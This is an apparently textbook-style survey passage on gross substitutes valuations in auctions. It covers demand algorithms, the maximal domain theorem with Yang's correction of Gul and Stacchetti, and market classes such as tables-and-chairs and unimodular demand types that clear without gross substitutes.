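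The greedy algorithm for demand starts with the empty bundle and repeatedly adds the item that increases utility the most, stopping when no item increases it. A valuation satisfies gross substitutes exactly when this algorithm finds a demanded bundle at every price list. Paes Leme builds the proof on work by Dress and Terhalle. The algorithm adds at most m items and compares at most m candidates each time, so an auctioneer can answer a demand query with roughly m² value queries.

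**Three items at a time.** Reijnierse, van Gellekom and Potters found a condition that does not mention prices. Write v(i | S) for the value that item i adds to a bundle S, and v(ij | S) for the value that i and j add together. A valuation satisfies gross substitutes exactly when it is submodular and, for every bundle S and any three other items i, j and k,

v(ij | S) + v(k | S) ≤ max{ v(i | S) + v(jk | S), v(j | S) + v(ik | S) }.

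The inequality is easier to apply in terms of overlaps. The overlap of i and j is v(i | S) + v(j | S) − v(ij | S), the value lost because the two items partly serve the same purpose. Submodularity means that no overlap is negative. Subtracting v(i | S) + v(j | S) + v(k | S) from both sides of the inequality shows that the overlap of i and j is at least the smaller of the other two. This must hold whichever of the three items is labelled k, so the two smallest overlaps must be equal.

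For instance, suppose a unit-demand bidder values three items at 5, 3 and 2. The overlap of two items is the smaller of their values, so the overlaps are 3, 2 and 2, and the smallest occurs twice. Gross substitutes valuations have zero volume because they require this tie.

With 30 items there are 4,060 sets of three, each with about 134 million bundles S of the remaining items, so checking every case would take about 545 billion comparisons. The condition is more useful for proving that a whole family of valuations satisfies gross substitutes, or for ruling gross substitutes out, since a single failure is enough.

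### A capped bidder that fails every check

Suppose a bidder values items a, b and c at 1, 1 and 2, and values a bundle at the sum of its items' values or 2, whichever is smaller. This budget-additive valuation is the capped example from the opening section with every number halved. The table shows the bidder's utility from each bundle at three price lists.

| Bundle | Value | Prices 0.50, 0.50, 1 | Prices 1, 0.50, 1 | Prices 0.50, 0.50, 1.10 |
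|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| b | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| c | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| a, b | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| a, c | 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |
| b, c | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| a, b, c | 2 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.10 |

At the first price list, the bidder demands either {a, b} or {c}. When the price of a rises to 1, the bidder demands only {c}. This violates the gross substitutes definition because the bidder drops b even though its price has not changed.

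Single improvement and greedy demand both fail at the third price list. The best bundle is {a, b}, with a utility of 1. A bidder who holds only c has a utility of 0.90. Adding a or b lowers it to 0.40, swapping c for either one lowers it to 0.50, and dropping c lowers it to 0, so no single change helps. The greedy algorithm also misses {a, b}, because it picks c first and then stops when neither a nor b is worth adding.

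The three-item check doesn't use prices. The overlap of a and b is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and the overlap of c with either of them is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. The smallest overlap occurs only once, so the valuation fails the check. Together a and b can replace c, but neither can replace it alone, so once a becomes too expensive, the buyer can no longer use b in place of c.

With the cap, the valuation still satisfies gross substitutes if every item has the same value. The bundle's value then depends only on how many items it contains, and each extra item adds no more than the one before. Every valuation with these two properties satisfies gross substitutes.

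### Building valuations that pass

A seller who designs a bidding format can limit bidders to valuations that are certain to pass the check. However, the sum of valuations that each satisfy gross substitutes can fail it. Suppose a bidder has three uses for items a, b and c. In the first, each item is worth 1, but b and c are duplicates, so having both is worth no more than having one. In the second, each item is worth 2 and the duplicates are a and c. In the third, each item is worth 3 and the duplicates are a and b. Each use on its own has one positive overlap and two that are zero, so it passes. If the same items can serve all three uses at once, the values add up and the overlaps become 1, 2 and 3. The smallest overlap occurs only once, so the combined valuation fails.

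The result is different if each item can serve only one use. Suppose a company divides any bundle it receives between two departments so as to maximize their total value. If both departments' valuations satisfy gross substitutes, so does the company's. Paes Leme proves this by running the price-raising procedure inside the company.

Repeating this with many unit-demand departments gives the assignment valuations, in which a firm fills several positions with one worker each. *Gross Substitutes Condition and Discrete Concavity for Multi-Unit Valuations* (Shioura and Tamura, 2015) lists further families. In one, the items fall into nested categories, such as cities within regions, and the bidder gets diminishing value from additional items in each category.

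### Computing an equilibrium

The price-raising procedure is easy to explain but can be slow. Let M be the largest value any bidder has for the full set of items. Each price can rise at most M/δ times, so prices rise at most mM/δ times in total. If the greedy algorithm finds the demanded bundles, the procedure takes on the order of m²(mM/δ + n) steps.

If values are whole numbers, the auctioneer can guarantee the best allocation by setting δ to 1/(2m). With 30 items and values of up to a million, the bound is 1.8 billion price rises. The bound grows in proportion to the values, so adding one digit to every value makes it ten times larger.

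Raising prices by a percentage is much faster. If each price starts at 0.01 and rises by 1% at a time, the same market needs at most about 56,000 increases, but the final welfare may be about 1% below the best.

The linear program from the previous section gives exact clearing prices and the best welfare, and the greedy algorithm can answer its demand queries when valuations are gross substitutes. But the auctioneer still needs an allocation. Nisan and Segal's method takes one item and calculates, for each bidder, the best welfare possible if that bidder gets it. For at least one bidder, this equals the overall best welfare, so the method gives the item to such a bidder and moves on to the next item. Paes Leme and Wong point out that this is very inefficient because it means solving about mn linear programs.

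Murota's combinatorial algorithms avoid linear programming. One adds items to the market one at a time and maintains a best allocation and clearing prices for the items added so far. Each new item starts at a price so high that nobody wants it. The algorithm then looks for the most valuable chain of trades that sells the item.

Suppose bidder X, who wants only one item, values a at 5 and b at 4, while bidder Y values a at 4 and b at 0. When a is the only item, X gets it. When b arrives, the best chain moves X from a to b and gives a to Y, which raises welfare from 5 to 8. Finding the best chain is a shortest-path problem, and the distances determine how much to change each price.

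Paes Leme and Wong sped up this approach so that it needs on the order of mn + m³ value queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, however large the values are. They also showed that when an auctioneer can see only the total demand for each item, gross substitutes reduces the number of queries needed to find clearing prices from roughly m² to roughly m.

An item's highest clearing price is the amount by which the best welfare falls if the item is removed, and its lowest is the amount by which the best welfare rises if a second copy is added. In the three-bidder market, removing item a reduces the best welfare from 9 to 4, so its highest price is 5. A second copy of a would go to bidder 3, who values it at 2, so its lowest price is 2. Gross substitutes also have a special property. Given two lists of clearing prices, taking the lower price for each item always gives another list of clearing prices,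 as does taking the higher. All the items can therefore have their lowest clearing prices at once, or all their highest.

Clearing prices can coordinate the bidders without tie-breaking when each bidder demands only one bundle at those prices. Paes Leme and Wong also showed that, for gross substitutes valuations, such prices exist exactly when the market has only one best allocation, as in the three-bidder market.

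### The link to discrete convex analysis

Murota developed his algorithms for valuated matroids, an algebraic structure that Dress and Wenzel had introduced, and he did not mention gross substitutes in his original paper. The study of valuated matroids grew into discrete convex analysis, which extends the theory of convex and concave functions to whole-number points. One of its central concepts is M♮-concavity (read "M-natural").

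A valuation is M♮-concave if it passes an exchange test. For any two bundles S and T, it must be possible to move any item that is in S but not in T from S to T, with at most one item moving back, without lowering the total value of the two bundles. The capped valuation fails when S is {a, b} and T is {c}, which are worth 4 in total. Moving a to T leaves {b} and {a, c}, worth 3 in total. If c also moves to S, the bundles become {b, c} and {a}, again worth 3.

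Fujishige and Yang proved in *A Note on Kelso and Crawford's Gross Substitutes Condition* (2003) that a valuation satisfies gross substitutes if and only if it is M♮-concave. The equivalence let economists use Murota's algorithms. It also explains why single improvement works. Every local maximum of an M♮-concave function is a global maximum, so a search that takes only small steps still reaches the best bundle.

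Clearing prices minimise the function f from the previous section, which adds the bidders' best utilities to the sum of all prices. Under gross substitutes, f is L♮-convex, which is the counterpart for prices of M♮-concavity. Suppose all values and current prices are whole numbers, and no item's price is above its lowest clearing price. If any price is below that level, the auctioneer can reduce f by raising the prices of some set of items by 1, but must choose the right set.

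### Auctions for bidders who want several items

When each bidder wants one item, it is fairly easy to see which items have too many takers. It is harder when bidders want bundles. Gul and Stacchetti illustrate the problem with two bidders and these values:

| Bidder | a | b | a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

At prices of zero, both bidders want both items, so the auctioneer raises both prices together. At 3 each, bidder 1 is indifferent between b alone and the pair, while bidder 2 still wants the pair. Bidder 1 can do without a but not b, so the auctioneer raises only the price of b, to 4. Bidder 1 is now equally happy with a, b or the pair, and would give up either item but not both. The auctioneer therefore raises both prices again, until they reach 6 for a and 7 for b. Bidder 2 is then content with b alone, bidder 1 takes a, and the auction stops at the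 lowest clearing prices.

In general, a bidder's minimum demand from a set of items X is the fewest items from X in any bundle the bidder demands. If these minimum demands add up to more than the number of items in X, the set is overdemanded, and the difference is its excess. Raising every price in X by 1 reduces f by this excess.

Gul and Stacchetti's auction finds the smallest set with the largest excess and raises the prices in it. It chooses the smallest because a larger set can include items whose prices don't need to rise. At prices of 3 each, for example, the minimum demands on {a, b} add up to three, so the set has an excess of one. But b alone also has an excess of one, so there is no reason to raise the price of a as well.

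Murota and Shioura (2026), in *Extension of Excess Demand Ascending Auction to Multi-Demand Model*, showed that the auctioneer can raise the prices of any set whose excess would shrink if any items were left out, and the auction will still end at the lowest clearing prices. Andersson, Andersson and Talman had proved the same for unit-demand bidders in 2013. Murota and Shioura present their result as a more general framework rather than a faster algorithm. Choosing the largest such set each time takes the fewest steps, equal to the largest increase that any single price needs. In the two-bidder example, that is seven steps of 1. Other choices may take more steps, up to the sum of all the increases, which is 13 here.

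Their result also covers sales with several identical units of each item, where all units of a type have the same price. The ordinary definition of gross substitutes is too weak for such sales. If there is only one type of item, there are no other items whose demand could fall when its price rises, so every valuation satisfies the definition. Even the two-item market without clearing prices meets it if a and b are two units of the same type. Milgrom and Strulovici's strong gross substitutes condition, which Murota and Shioura assume, fixes this by treating every unit as a separate item with its own price.

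Prices can also adjust without an auctioneer who sees all the demands at once. *Decentralized Dynamics in Trading Networks* (Finster, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) studies markets in which participants can both buy and sell. In one process, a randomly chosen participant reports its demand at public prices, and the prices of the trades it rejects move by a small step. Under a version of gross substitutes for such networks, fixed steps bring prices close to clearing prices with high probability, and suitably shrinking steps make them converge exactly. In a second process, participants negotiate in pairs without public prices. Their offers also approach clearing prices, but the offers can keep cycling nearby without the participants settling on the right trades. The resulting loss of welfare can persist however small the steps are.

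### Why bidders may not report their true demand

All of these procedures assume that bidders report their demand truthfully. A bidder who wants several items may do better by asking for fewer, because asking for more can raise the price of the items it ends up buying. In Gul and Stacchetti's example, bidder 2 ends up with b at a price of 7, for a utility of 1. If it had acted from the start as if it had no use for a, bidder 1 would have kept a for free and given up b once the price of b reached 4, since b adds only 4 to the value of a. Bidder 2 would then have won b at a price of 4, for a utility of 4.

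The lower price of 4 is also what bidder 2 pays under the VCG rule, because its presence reduces bidder 1's value from 12, for both items, to 8, for a alone. The lowest clearing price of 7 is higher because it equals the welfare that a second copy of b would add, including bidder 2's own gain. Gul and Stacchetti proved that truthful bidding is an equilibrium of their auction if the lowest clearing prices match the VCG payments, as they do for unit-demand bidders. They also showed that no dynamic auction, which they define as a rule that adjusts prices in response to demand, can reveal enough information to calculate VCG payments for all gross substitutes valuations.

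A bidder who asks for fewer items than it wants can also change who wins. *On the Efficiency of the Walrasian Mechanism* (Babaioff, Lucier and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two items and two bidders. The first bidder wants a single item and values either at slightly more than 1, say 1.10. The second wants both and values each at 2. If both bid truthfully, the lowest clearing prices are 1.10 each, and the second bidder buys both items for a utility of 1.80. If the second bidder asks for only one item, the first bidder takes the other and both prices stay at zero, so the second bidder's utility rises to 2, but welfare falls from 4 to 3.10.

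Babaioff and colleagues also bounded the loss of welfare. They considered equilibria, in which no bidder can gain by changing only its own bid, and assumed that bidders never risk paying more than their items are worth to them. If all valuations satisfy gross substitutes, the welfare is at least a quarter of the best possible, however many bidders and items there are. In the worst example they found, about half the welfare is lost. Two unit-demand bidders each bid only on the item they like less, and neither can gain by switching to its preferred item because the other has bid too much for it. Truthful bidding is also an equilibrium in this example, and it gives the best allocation. Under these assumptions, some equilibrium always reaches the best allocation, but the bidders may end up at a different one.

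## Why the guarantee stops at gross substitutes

Kelso and Crawford's procedure only works if every bidder's valuation satisfies gross substitutes. No other procedure can guarantee clearing prices under a looser condition, such as submodularity, because such prices may not exist. Gul and Stacchetti proved that for any valuation that fails gross substitutes, there are unit-demand opponents with whom no clearing prices exist.

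The maximal domain theorem applies to any class of valuations that guarantees the market clears, whichever bidders from the class take part. If such a class contains every unit-demand valuation, then every valuation in it must satisfy gross substitutes. The gross substitutes class contains every unit-demand valuation and gives the guarantee, so it is the largest class that does both.

Milgrom (2000), in *Putting Auction Theory to Work*, showed that if the possible valuations include all gross substitutes valuations and at least one other, some combination of bidders has no clearing prices. Gul and Stacchetti's version is stronger because the other bidders only need to be unit-demand bidders.

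### Three submodular bidders and no clearing prices

The capped bidder from the previous section values a, b and c at 1, 1 and 2, with a cap of 2 on any bundle. A bidder could easily have such a valuation. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that a bidder for spectrum licences in overlapping regions might value a set of them by the total population it covers. If licence c covers a region of two million people, and a and b each cover a different half of that population, the bidder's values, in millions, match those of the capped bidder.

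Add two unit-demand bidders:

| Bidder | a | b | c | Value of a larger bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | The sum, up to 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 if it contains c, otherwise 0 |

The best welfare with whole bundles is 3. If bidders 2 and 3 both get an item they want, only a or b is left for bidder 1, so each bidder gets a value of 1. If either of them does not, the other gets at most 1 and bidder 1 gets at most 2.

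Dividing the items into fractions gives higher welfare than any allocation of whole items. Suppose bidder 1 gets half of {a, b} and half of {c}, bidder 2 gets half of a and half of b, and bidder 3 gets half of c. Welfare is then 2 + 1 + 0.50 = 3.50. At prices of 0.50, 0.50 and 1 for a, b and c, the bidders' best utilities are 1, 0.50 and 0. These utilities and prices add up to 3.50, so no fractional allocation can exceed that welfare. By the Bikhchandani-Mamer test, the market has no clearing prices.

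We can also see this from prices alone. One of the best allocations gives a and b to bidder 1 and c to bidder 3. Bidder 2 accepts getting nothing only if a and b cost at least 1 each, and bidder 1 buys the pair only if they cost at most 2 together. So each costs exactly 1, which leaves bidder 1 with a utility of 0. But bidder 3 buys c only if it costs at most 1, and at any such price bidder 1 would rather have c, which gives it a utility of at least 1. No prices support this best allocation, so by the second welfare theorem the market has no clearing prices.

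All three valuations are submodular, so owning some items never makes another more valuable to a bidder. Lehmann and colleagues call submodularity "the correct economic notion capturing absolute lack of complementarity". In that sense, the market fails without any complements. But bidder 1's demand still links a and b, since at prices of 0.50, 0.50 and 1 the bidder wants both or neither.

### Building the opponents

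The general proof relies on the same conflict between a bidder who wants two items together or not at all and another who wants exactly one of them.

A lemma from Paes Leme supplies the first bidder. If a valuation fails gross substitutes, then at some item prices the bidder demands exactly two bundles. One is a set S, possibly empty, plus two items, i and j. The other is either S alone or S plus a single different item, k. If it is S alone, i and j are complements once the bidder has S. If it is S plus k, the bidder is like the capped one, for whom i and j together replace k.

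In the case with k, the prices come directly from the failed three-item condition. Take S to be empty and let φ be the amount by which the condition fails:

φ = v(ij) + v(k) − max{ v(i) + v(jk), v(j) + v(ik) }.

The prices are then

- pᵢ = v(ij) − v(j) − φ/2;
- pⱼ = v(ij) − v(i) − φ/2;
- pₖ = v(k) + v(ij) − v(i) − v(j) − φ.

For the capped bidder, φ = 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, which gives the prices of 0.50, 0.50 and 1 used above.

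Now add these unit-demand opponents:

- one who would pay slightly more than pᵢ for i, or the same amount more than pⱼ for j;
- if there is an item k, one who would pay exactly pₖ for it;
- for each item outside both bundles, one who would pay more for it than the original bidder ever could.

We price each item in the last group at what its own bidder would pay. Only the original bidder wants the items in S, so their prices can be zero.

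A best fractional allocation gives the original bidder half of each of its two bundles. The opponent who wants i or j gets half of each, the opponent who wants k gets half of k, and each remaining opponent gets its own item. This allocation is optimal because it satisfies the linear program's complementary slackness conditions: at these prices, everyone receives only fractions of bundles they demand, and every item with a positive price sells completely.

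For clearing prices to exist, some allocation of whole bundles would have to reach the welfare of the fractional optimum, and so meet the same conditions at the same prices. If the original bidder gets both i and j, the opponent who wants one of them gets neither. If the original bidder gets neither, that opponent takes one and the other stays unsold at a positive price. So no allocation of whole bundles reaches the fractional optimum, and no prices clear the market.

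### An error in the original proof

Gul and Stacchetti instead started from a bundle A that the bidder does not demand but cannot improve by adding, dropping or swapping one item. They compared A with the closest better bundle and constructed competing bidders based on the items in which the two differ.

Yang (2016), in *On the Maximal Domain Theorem*, found that this construction can fail when the better bundle lacks several items of A and has one new item. In Yang's counterexample, bidder 1 values a or c alone at 3, b at 5 with or without one of the other items, and any bundle containing both a and c at 7. At prices of 2 for a, 1 for b and 2 for c, the bundle {a, c} gives a utility of 3. Adding, removing or swapping one item doesn't improve on this, but b alone gives 4. The 1999 construction adds bidder 2, who would pay 10 for a or c, and bidder 3, who would pay 10 for a or c, or 9 for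 b.

The prices just given clear the market, although these three bidders were supposed to have no clearing prices. Bidder 1 buys b, bidder 2 buys a and bidder 3 buys c. The original argument required bidder 3 to get b, but at these prices bidder 3 gets a utility of 8 from any of the three items, so it is content with c and leaves b to bidder 1.

The theorem still holds, because other opponents leave no Walrasian equilibrium. Bidder 1 values a and c at 7 together but 3 each, so they are complements. If one opponent would pay 10 for b and another would pay 4 for either a or c, the best whole-bundle welfare is 17 and the best fractional welfare is at least 17.50. The *Journal of Economic Theory*, which had printed the original proof, published Yang's correction in 2017.

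Yang's own proof uses a new test for gross substitutes. Whenever a bundle is not demanded, the bidder must be able to improve it by dropping at most one item and adding any number of others. This looks weaker than the single improvement property, which allows only one addition, but Yang proved that it is also equivalent to gross substitutes. The capped bidder fails the test when a, b and c are priced at 0.50, 0.50 and 0.90. Holding a and b gives a utility of 1, and c alone would give 1.10. Every bundle that keeps a or b gives at most 1, so the bidder can improve only by dropping both.

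Yang also showed that one opponent is enough. For the capped bidder, one such opponent values a and b at 0.25 each and c at 1, and gets an extra 1 from having at least one of a and b. The best allocation gives c to the capped bidder and the other two items to the opponent, for a welfare of 2 + 1.50 = 3.50. Having one of a and b already earns the opponent the extra 1, so the other adds only 0.25, and neither can cost more than that if the opponent is to buy both. The opponent leaves c alone only if c costs at least 1. At such prices, the capped bidder gets at most 1 from c and at least 1.50 from a and b, so it will not buy c.

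This opponent's valuation is the sum of an additive valuation and a unit-demand valuation. The sum satisfies gross substitutes because adding an additive valuation affects demand in the same way as a fixed discount on each item. Yang's result needs only one opponent, but allows it a slightly more general valuation than Gul and Stacchetti's result does. Because one opponent is enough, a seller cannot restore the guarantee for a looser condition by limiting the number of bidders, unless only one is allowed.

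The maximal domain theorem also gives a short proof, due to Lehmann and colleagues, of the earlier result that a company has a gross substitutes valuation if it divides its items between two gross substitutes departments. Suppose the company's valuation failed gross substitutes. Then, by the theorem, there would be gross substitutes opponents with whom the company's market has no clearing prices. But if the departments bid separately against the same opponents, every bidder satisfies gross substitutes, so clearing prices exist. At those prices, the company demands the two departments' combined bundles, so the original market also clears, which is a contradiction.

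### How small the gross substitutes class is

The guarantee stops at a very small class. As the opening section mentioned, gross substitutes valuations have zero volume when there are three or more items, while submodular valuations have positive volume. To see why, take any three items and compare the sums

v(ab) + v(c), v(ac) + v(b) and v(bc) + v(a).

The three-item condition requires a tie for the largest sum, and each possible tie is one linear equation in the bundle values. The valuations that satisfy one such equation form a flat slice of the space of all valuations, and this slice has zero volume. Lehmann and colleagues proved that all gross substitutes valuations on three items lie in the union of three such slices, and adding items only adds more equations.

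The proof that submodular valuations have positive volume starts with one submodular valuation and shows that it stays submodular under small changes. In this valuation, the first item a bidder gets adds 1/2, the second adds 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. With three items, any single item is worth 0.50, any pair 0.75 and all three 0.875. The value of every non-empty bundle can move by up to 1/32 in either direction, independently of the others, and the valuation stays submodular.

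That starting valuation also satisfies gross substitutes, because all three sums are 1.25. Raising the value of {a, b} from 0.75 to 0.76 increases the first sum to 1.26 and leaves the others at 1.25. The valuation is still submodular but no longer satisfies gross substitutes, so by the maximal domain theorem a Walrasian equilibrium is no longer guaranteed.

With φ = 0.01, the prices are 0.255 each for a and b and 0.25 for c, and the bidder demands either {a, b} or {c}. The formulas above give two opponents, one who would pay 0.30 for a or b and another who would pay 0.25 for c. The highest total welfare is 1.05 if bundles must be assigned whole and 1.055 if they can be assigned fractionally, so no item prices clear the market.

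The gap in this market is less than half a percent of welfare. In the earlier market with the capped bidder, it is 0.50 out of a welfare of 3. The maximal domain theorem does not distinguish between the two cases because it concerns only whether exact clearing prices exist. A valuation that narrowly misses gross substitutes is much less of a problem for a seller who can accept a small amount of unmet demand.

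With only two items, gross substitutes and submodularity are the same condition. The part of gross substitutes that compares three items doesn't apply, and the rest requires only that the pair be worth no more than the sum of the two items' separate values, which is submodularity. Every two-item market with submodular bidders therefore has clearing prices, so a market without complements can lack them only if it has at least three items.

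### What depends on the other bidders

Some economists call gross substitutes necessary for clearing prices. Azevedo, Weyl and White, in *Walrasian equilibrium in large quasi linear markets*, put "necessary" in quotation marks and explain that it refers to a maximal domain. Gross substitutes are necessary to guarantee clearing prices against every set of opponents, but a particular market can clear without them.

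In the three-bidder market with the capped bidder, removing any one bidder lets the market clear with all prices at zero. Without bidder 3, bidder 1 takes c and bidder 2 takes a. Without bidder 2, bidder 1 takes a and b and bidder 3 takes c. Without bidder 1, the other two want different items.

The market also clears if all three bidders stay but bidder 2 would pay at most 0.50 for a or b. At prices of 0.50 for a, 0.50 for b and 1 for c, bidder 2 is content to buy nothing, bidder 1 buys a and b, and bidder 3 buys c. If bidder 2 would pay more than 0.50, the best fractional welfare exceeds the best whole-bundle welfare, so no prices clear the market.

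A market can clear even when no bidder satisfies gross substitutes. Suppose the only bidders are two copies of the capped bidder. At prices of 0.50, 0.50 and 1, each is indifferent between buying a and b together and buying c alone. This indifference causes trouble in the three-bidder market, but here it lets one bidder buy a and b while the other buys c. Each gets a bundle it demands, and their total welfare is 4, the most that two bidders capped at 2 can reach.

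The zero-volume result concerns the space of valuations, not the space of markets, so it does not imply that a submodular market with randomly chosen values almost never clears. Suppose bidder 2 would pay 0.30 for a or b, and set prices of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.90. Bidder 1 then gains 1.20 from a and b together and at most 1.10 from any other bundle. Bidder 2 would lose at least 0.10 by buying, and bidder 3 gains 0.10 from c. Every bidder prefers its own bundle by at least 0.10, so the same prices still clear the market if we change the value of every non-empty bundle by up to 0.05.

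Almost all such changes leave bidder 1 outside gross substitutes, so the set of markets that clear without the condition has positive volume. The set of markets that fail to clear also has positive volume, because changes of up to 0.05 cannot close the gap between 3 and 3.50 in the original three-bidder market. How often submodular markets clear depends on which bidders tend to appear together, and we cannot estimate that frequency from the volume of the gross substitutes class.

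## Markets outside gross substitutes that still clear

The maximal domain theorem applies only to classes that contain every unit-demand valuation. Roughgarden points out in his Barbados lectures that a class that omits some of them may go beyond gross substitutes and still guarantee clearing prices. Economists have found several such classes, and in each one the bidders have to agree on something, such as which items go together.

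### Tables and chairs

Suppose a seller has tables and chairs. Every buyer sees the tables as substitutes for each other, and likewise the chairs, but finds a chair more useful with a table. Sun and Yang proved in 2006 that clearing prices always exist in such a market if raising the price of a table never makes a buyer drop another table or add a chair, and the same holds with tables and chairs swapped. Shioura and Yang (2015) extended the result to several units of each item in *Equilibrium, Auction, and Generalized Gross Substitutes and Complements*.

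For example, two bidders compete for two tables, s and t, and one chair. Neither bidder gains anything from a second table or from the chair alone.

| Bidder | s alone | t alone | s and chair | t and chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The best allocation gives s and the chair to bidder 1 and t to bidder 2, for a welfare of 8. Prices of 1 for s, 0.50 for t and 4 for the chair clear the market. Neither bidder satisfies gross substitutes, because each would give up the chair if tables became too expensive.

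The guarantee holds because relabelling the goods turns the market into a gross substitutes market. Each bidder's purchase can be described by the tables it gets and the chairs it goes without. When tables become more expensive, a bidder is more willing to go without a chair, so going without a chair is a substitute for a table. Each chair goes to one of the n bidders, and the other n − 1 go without it. The relabelled market therefore has one unit of each table and n − 1 units of each missing chair, and the existence result for gross substitutes with identical units applies. A chair's price is minus the price of going without it.

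Other tools for gross substitutes carry over in the same way. Shioura and Yang's auction raises prices in one group while lowering them in the other. Their version of the single improvement test lets a bidder add an item, drop an item, swap one item for another in the same group, or add or drop one item from each group together, such as a table and a chair.

The condition excludes a unit-demand bidder who would take either a table or a chair, like bidder B in the two-item market without clearing prices. The condition also requires all bidders to agree on the two groups, which is impossible in the three-pairs market. If a and b are in different groups, and so are b and c, then a and c must be in the same group, but the third bidder wants them together.

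### Links that form a tree

Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo found another class of markets, in which some pairs of items are linked. A bundle is worth the sum of its item values plus an adjustment for each linked pair it contains. The adjustment is positive if the two items are complements and negative if they overlap. Its sign must be the same for all bidders, though its size can vary. Clearing prices always exist if the links form a tree, meaning they contain no loops.

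The capped bidder from the previous two sections fits this description. It values a, b and c at 1, 1 and 2, with an adjustment of −1 for each of two links, one between a and c and the other between b and c. All three items together are therefore worth 4 − 2 = 2, which is the cap.

The configuration linear program gives a short proof of the guarantee. Take an optimal fractional allocation that uses up every item, and draw a single winner for each item, with probabilities equal to the bidders' shares. A bidder with shares of 0.70 and 0.60 in two linked items then wins both with a probability between 0.30 and 0.60. Start with any item and work outwards along the links. Across a positive link, draw the next winner so that the same bidder gets both items as often as the shares allow, and across a negative link, as rarely as they allow. In both cases, one way of drawing reaches the limit for all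 bidders at once.

In a tree, each new item is linked to only one item that already has a winner, so these instructions never conflict. The draw gives at least as much welfare on average as the fractional allocation, so at least one of its outcomes does too. Every outcome allocates whole bundles, so the market clears by the Bikhchandani-Mamer test.

With two copies of the capped bidder, each receives half of {a, b} and half of {c}. The draw gives c to one and then a and b to the other, for a welfare of 4. The market with the capped bidder and two unit-demand opponents fails because the opponent who wants either a or b adds a link between those items that closes a loop. If the capped bidder wins c, the draw gives both a and b to that opponent, who can use only one.

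A unit-demand bidder who values all three of these items also closes the loop, because every two of them overlap, so the class excludes many unit-demand valuations.

### Unimodular demand types

Baldwin and Klemperer (2019) found a more general condition on how demand changes as prices move. At some prices, exactly two bundles are optimal for a bidder. The switch from one to the other is a vector with 1 for each item gained, −1 for each item lost and 0 for the rest. A demand type is a set of such vectors, and a valuation belongs to the type if the set contains the vector for each of its switches, in one direction or the other.

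Every market of a given demand type clears, whatever the supply, if and only if the type is unimodular. For a type that spans all m dimensions, this means that any m linearly independent vectors from it form a matrix with determinant 1 or −1. If the market has several units of an item, the valuations must also be concave.

The markets without clearing prices in earlier sections all break this condition:

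| Market | Switches | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| One bidder wants both items, another wants either | (1, 1), (1, −1) | −2 |
| Three bidders who each want a pair | (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| The capped bidder and two unit-demand opponents | (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | −2 |

The fractional solutions contain half shares because of the 2 in each row. In the three-pairs market, the bidders' shares of their pairs solve three linear equations, one for each item. By Cramer's rule, the determinant of these equations is the denominator of the solution. If the determinant were 1 or −1, the shares would be whole numbers.

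Under gross substitutes, a switch gains at most one item and loses at most one, and the set of all such switches is unimodular. A valuation outside gross substitutes has some switch that gains two items, or loses two. A unit-demand bidder can swap one of these items for the other, and combining the two switches gives a determinant of 2 or −2, as in the first row of the table. So no unimodular type can include both such a valuation and every unit-demand valuation. The tables-and-chairs class is also unimodular, because reversing the sign of every chair's entry can change only the sign of a determinant.

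Some unimodular types consist only of complements. If road segments lie on a single line and each bidder wants a consecutive stretch, the vectors are rows of consecutive 1s, which are always unimodular. Chen and Rudra's result for roads on a line is an example. *Existence of competitive equilibria in combinatorial auctions* (Lee, 2015) proves directly that an equilibrium exists for unimodular complements by showing that the linear program has a whole-bundle solution.

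Lee also showed that an ordinary combinatorial auction can clear without unimodularity. Suppose item d is a complement to each of a, b and c, with no other links between items. Bidders may switch between nothing and {d, a, b}, {d, a, c}, {d, b, c} or d alone. The vectors for these four changes have a determinant of 2 or −2, so unimodularity fails, but the market always clears because the links form a tree. This is consistent with Baldwin and Klemperer's theorem, which is about clearing at every possible supply, including two units of d, whereas a combinatorial auction sells one fixed set of items.

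### Two buyers, or small demands

*Equilibrium in Labor Markets with Few Firms* (Meir and Tennenholtz, 2013) studies firms that compete for workers. It covers two classes of valuations, one in which a firm's output depends on its workers' weights and one in which it depends on their influence in a social network. Neither class satisfies gross substitutes, but in both, a market with only two firms has clearing prices.

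A simple case with weights illustrates why two buyers are easier than three. Suppose both buyers assign the same weight to each item, and their values depend only on the total weight they get, with each extra unit adding no more than the last. In a fractional allocation, buyer 1 gets some average weight and buyer 2 gets the rest. As weight moves from one buyer to the other, the highest total value they can reach follows a curve made of straight segments, whose corners lie at the weights of whole bundles. The maximum is at a corner, so buyer 1 can take a bundle of exactly that weight and leave the other items to buyer 2. With a third buyer, those remaining items would have to be split between two buyers, and the items may not divide into bundles of the right weights.

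Yang showed that the capped bidder can fail to clear against a single opponent, but that opponent weighs the items differently.

Small demands do not guarantee clearing prices. In the three-pairs market and the market with the capped bidder, each bidder gets value from at most two items, yet neither market clears. A guarantee also depends on how bidders value groups of items. Suppose a supervisor can take on at most k students and values a group at the sum of its k best members. *Truth and Envy in Capacitated Allocation Games* (2010) proves that this valuation satisfies gross substitutes, so clearing prices exist when every bidder has a valuation of this kind. *Walrasian Equilibria in Markets with Small Demands* (Deligkas and colleagues) keeps the limit of k items but allows any values for groups up to that size, and clearing prices are then guaranteed only for k = 1.

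### Adding prices for pairs

All the guarantees so far use one price per item. Prices can also include a surcharge or discount for each pair of items in a bundle. If each bidder's value is a sum of item values and adjustments for pairs, there are always such prices at which every bidder receives a bundle they demand, even when the links between paired items form loops. But the result is not a Walrasian equilibrium, and the first welfare theorem no longer applies.

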